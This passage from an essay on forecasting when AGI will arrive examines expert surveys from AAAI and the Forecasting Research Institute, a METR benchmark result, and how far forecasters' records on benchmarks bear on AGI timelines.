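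One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put the probability of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, in a discussion of the post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*. The commenter argued that experts, including Hassabis, disagree with views common on the forum. But Hassabis's own forecast does not support such a low figure, since he had said in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away.

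### What experts said when asked

Sceptics often cite a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In its survey, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

That is evidence for premise 2, as AI researchers saw it at the time. It doesn't show when they expected AGI, because the question was about a method. Two respondents could each give scaling a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2041, and so both answer "unlikely". If scaling fails, one might give a new method a 40% chance of succeeding by then, and the other 1%. Their total probabilities of AGI by 2041 would be 46% and about 11%.

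Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists to forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that a certain kind of AI system existed. The system had to be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

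The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same assumption, the experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier.

The experts' median date of 2050 is 24 years away, but the range around it is wide. They give an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, which makes the overall chance by 2039 20%. Drawing a straight line between the 2039 and 2050 figures gives about 30% by 2041, or 24% overall. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance reaches 50% only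 around 2057.

These answers predate the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic. The panel also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. The panel's dates for AGI may also be too late, but a poor forecast of next year's test scores doesn't show by how much.

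### From test scores to AGI

Forecasters' record on benchmarks can show whether they tend to expect too little or too much from a trend. Anyone certain that AI progress will be slow because of what AI can't yet do should consider how often others have made that mistake since 2022. That record should also make them less sure of supporting claims, such as Bouchard's prediction that AI would improve only slowly at long tasks.

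We can't determine from the record the score at which AI becomes AGI. Lifland and Erdil could agree on every benchmark result for the next two years and still disagree by a decade about when AGI will arrive, because Erdil thinks the scores are weaker evidence of how well AI can do real work than Lifland does. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks over the rest of the century.

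Simple rules also have an advantage that disappears when something happens for the first time. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change. Such an algorithm would have been right about AGI every year since 1956, and will remain right until AGI arrives.

The tournament had one question closer to AGI itself, on whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' figure by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' figure by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.
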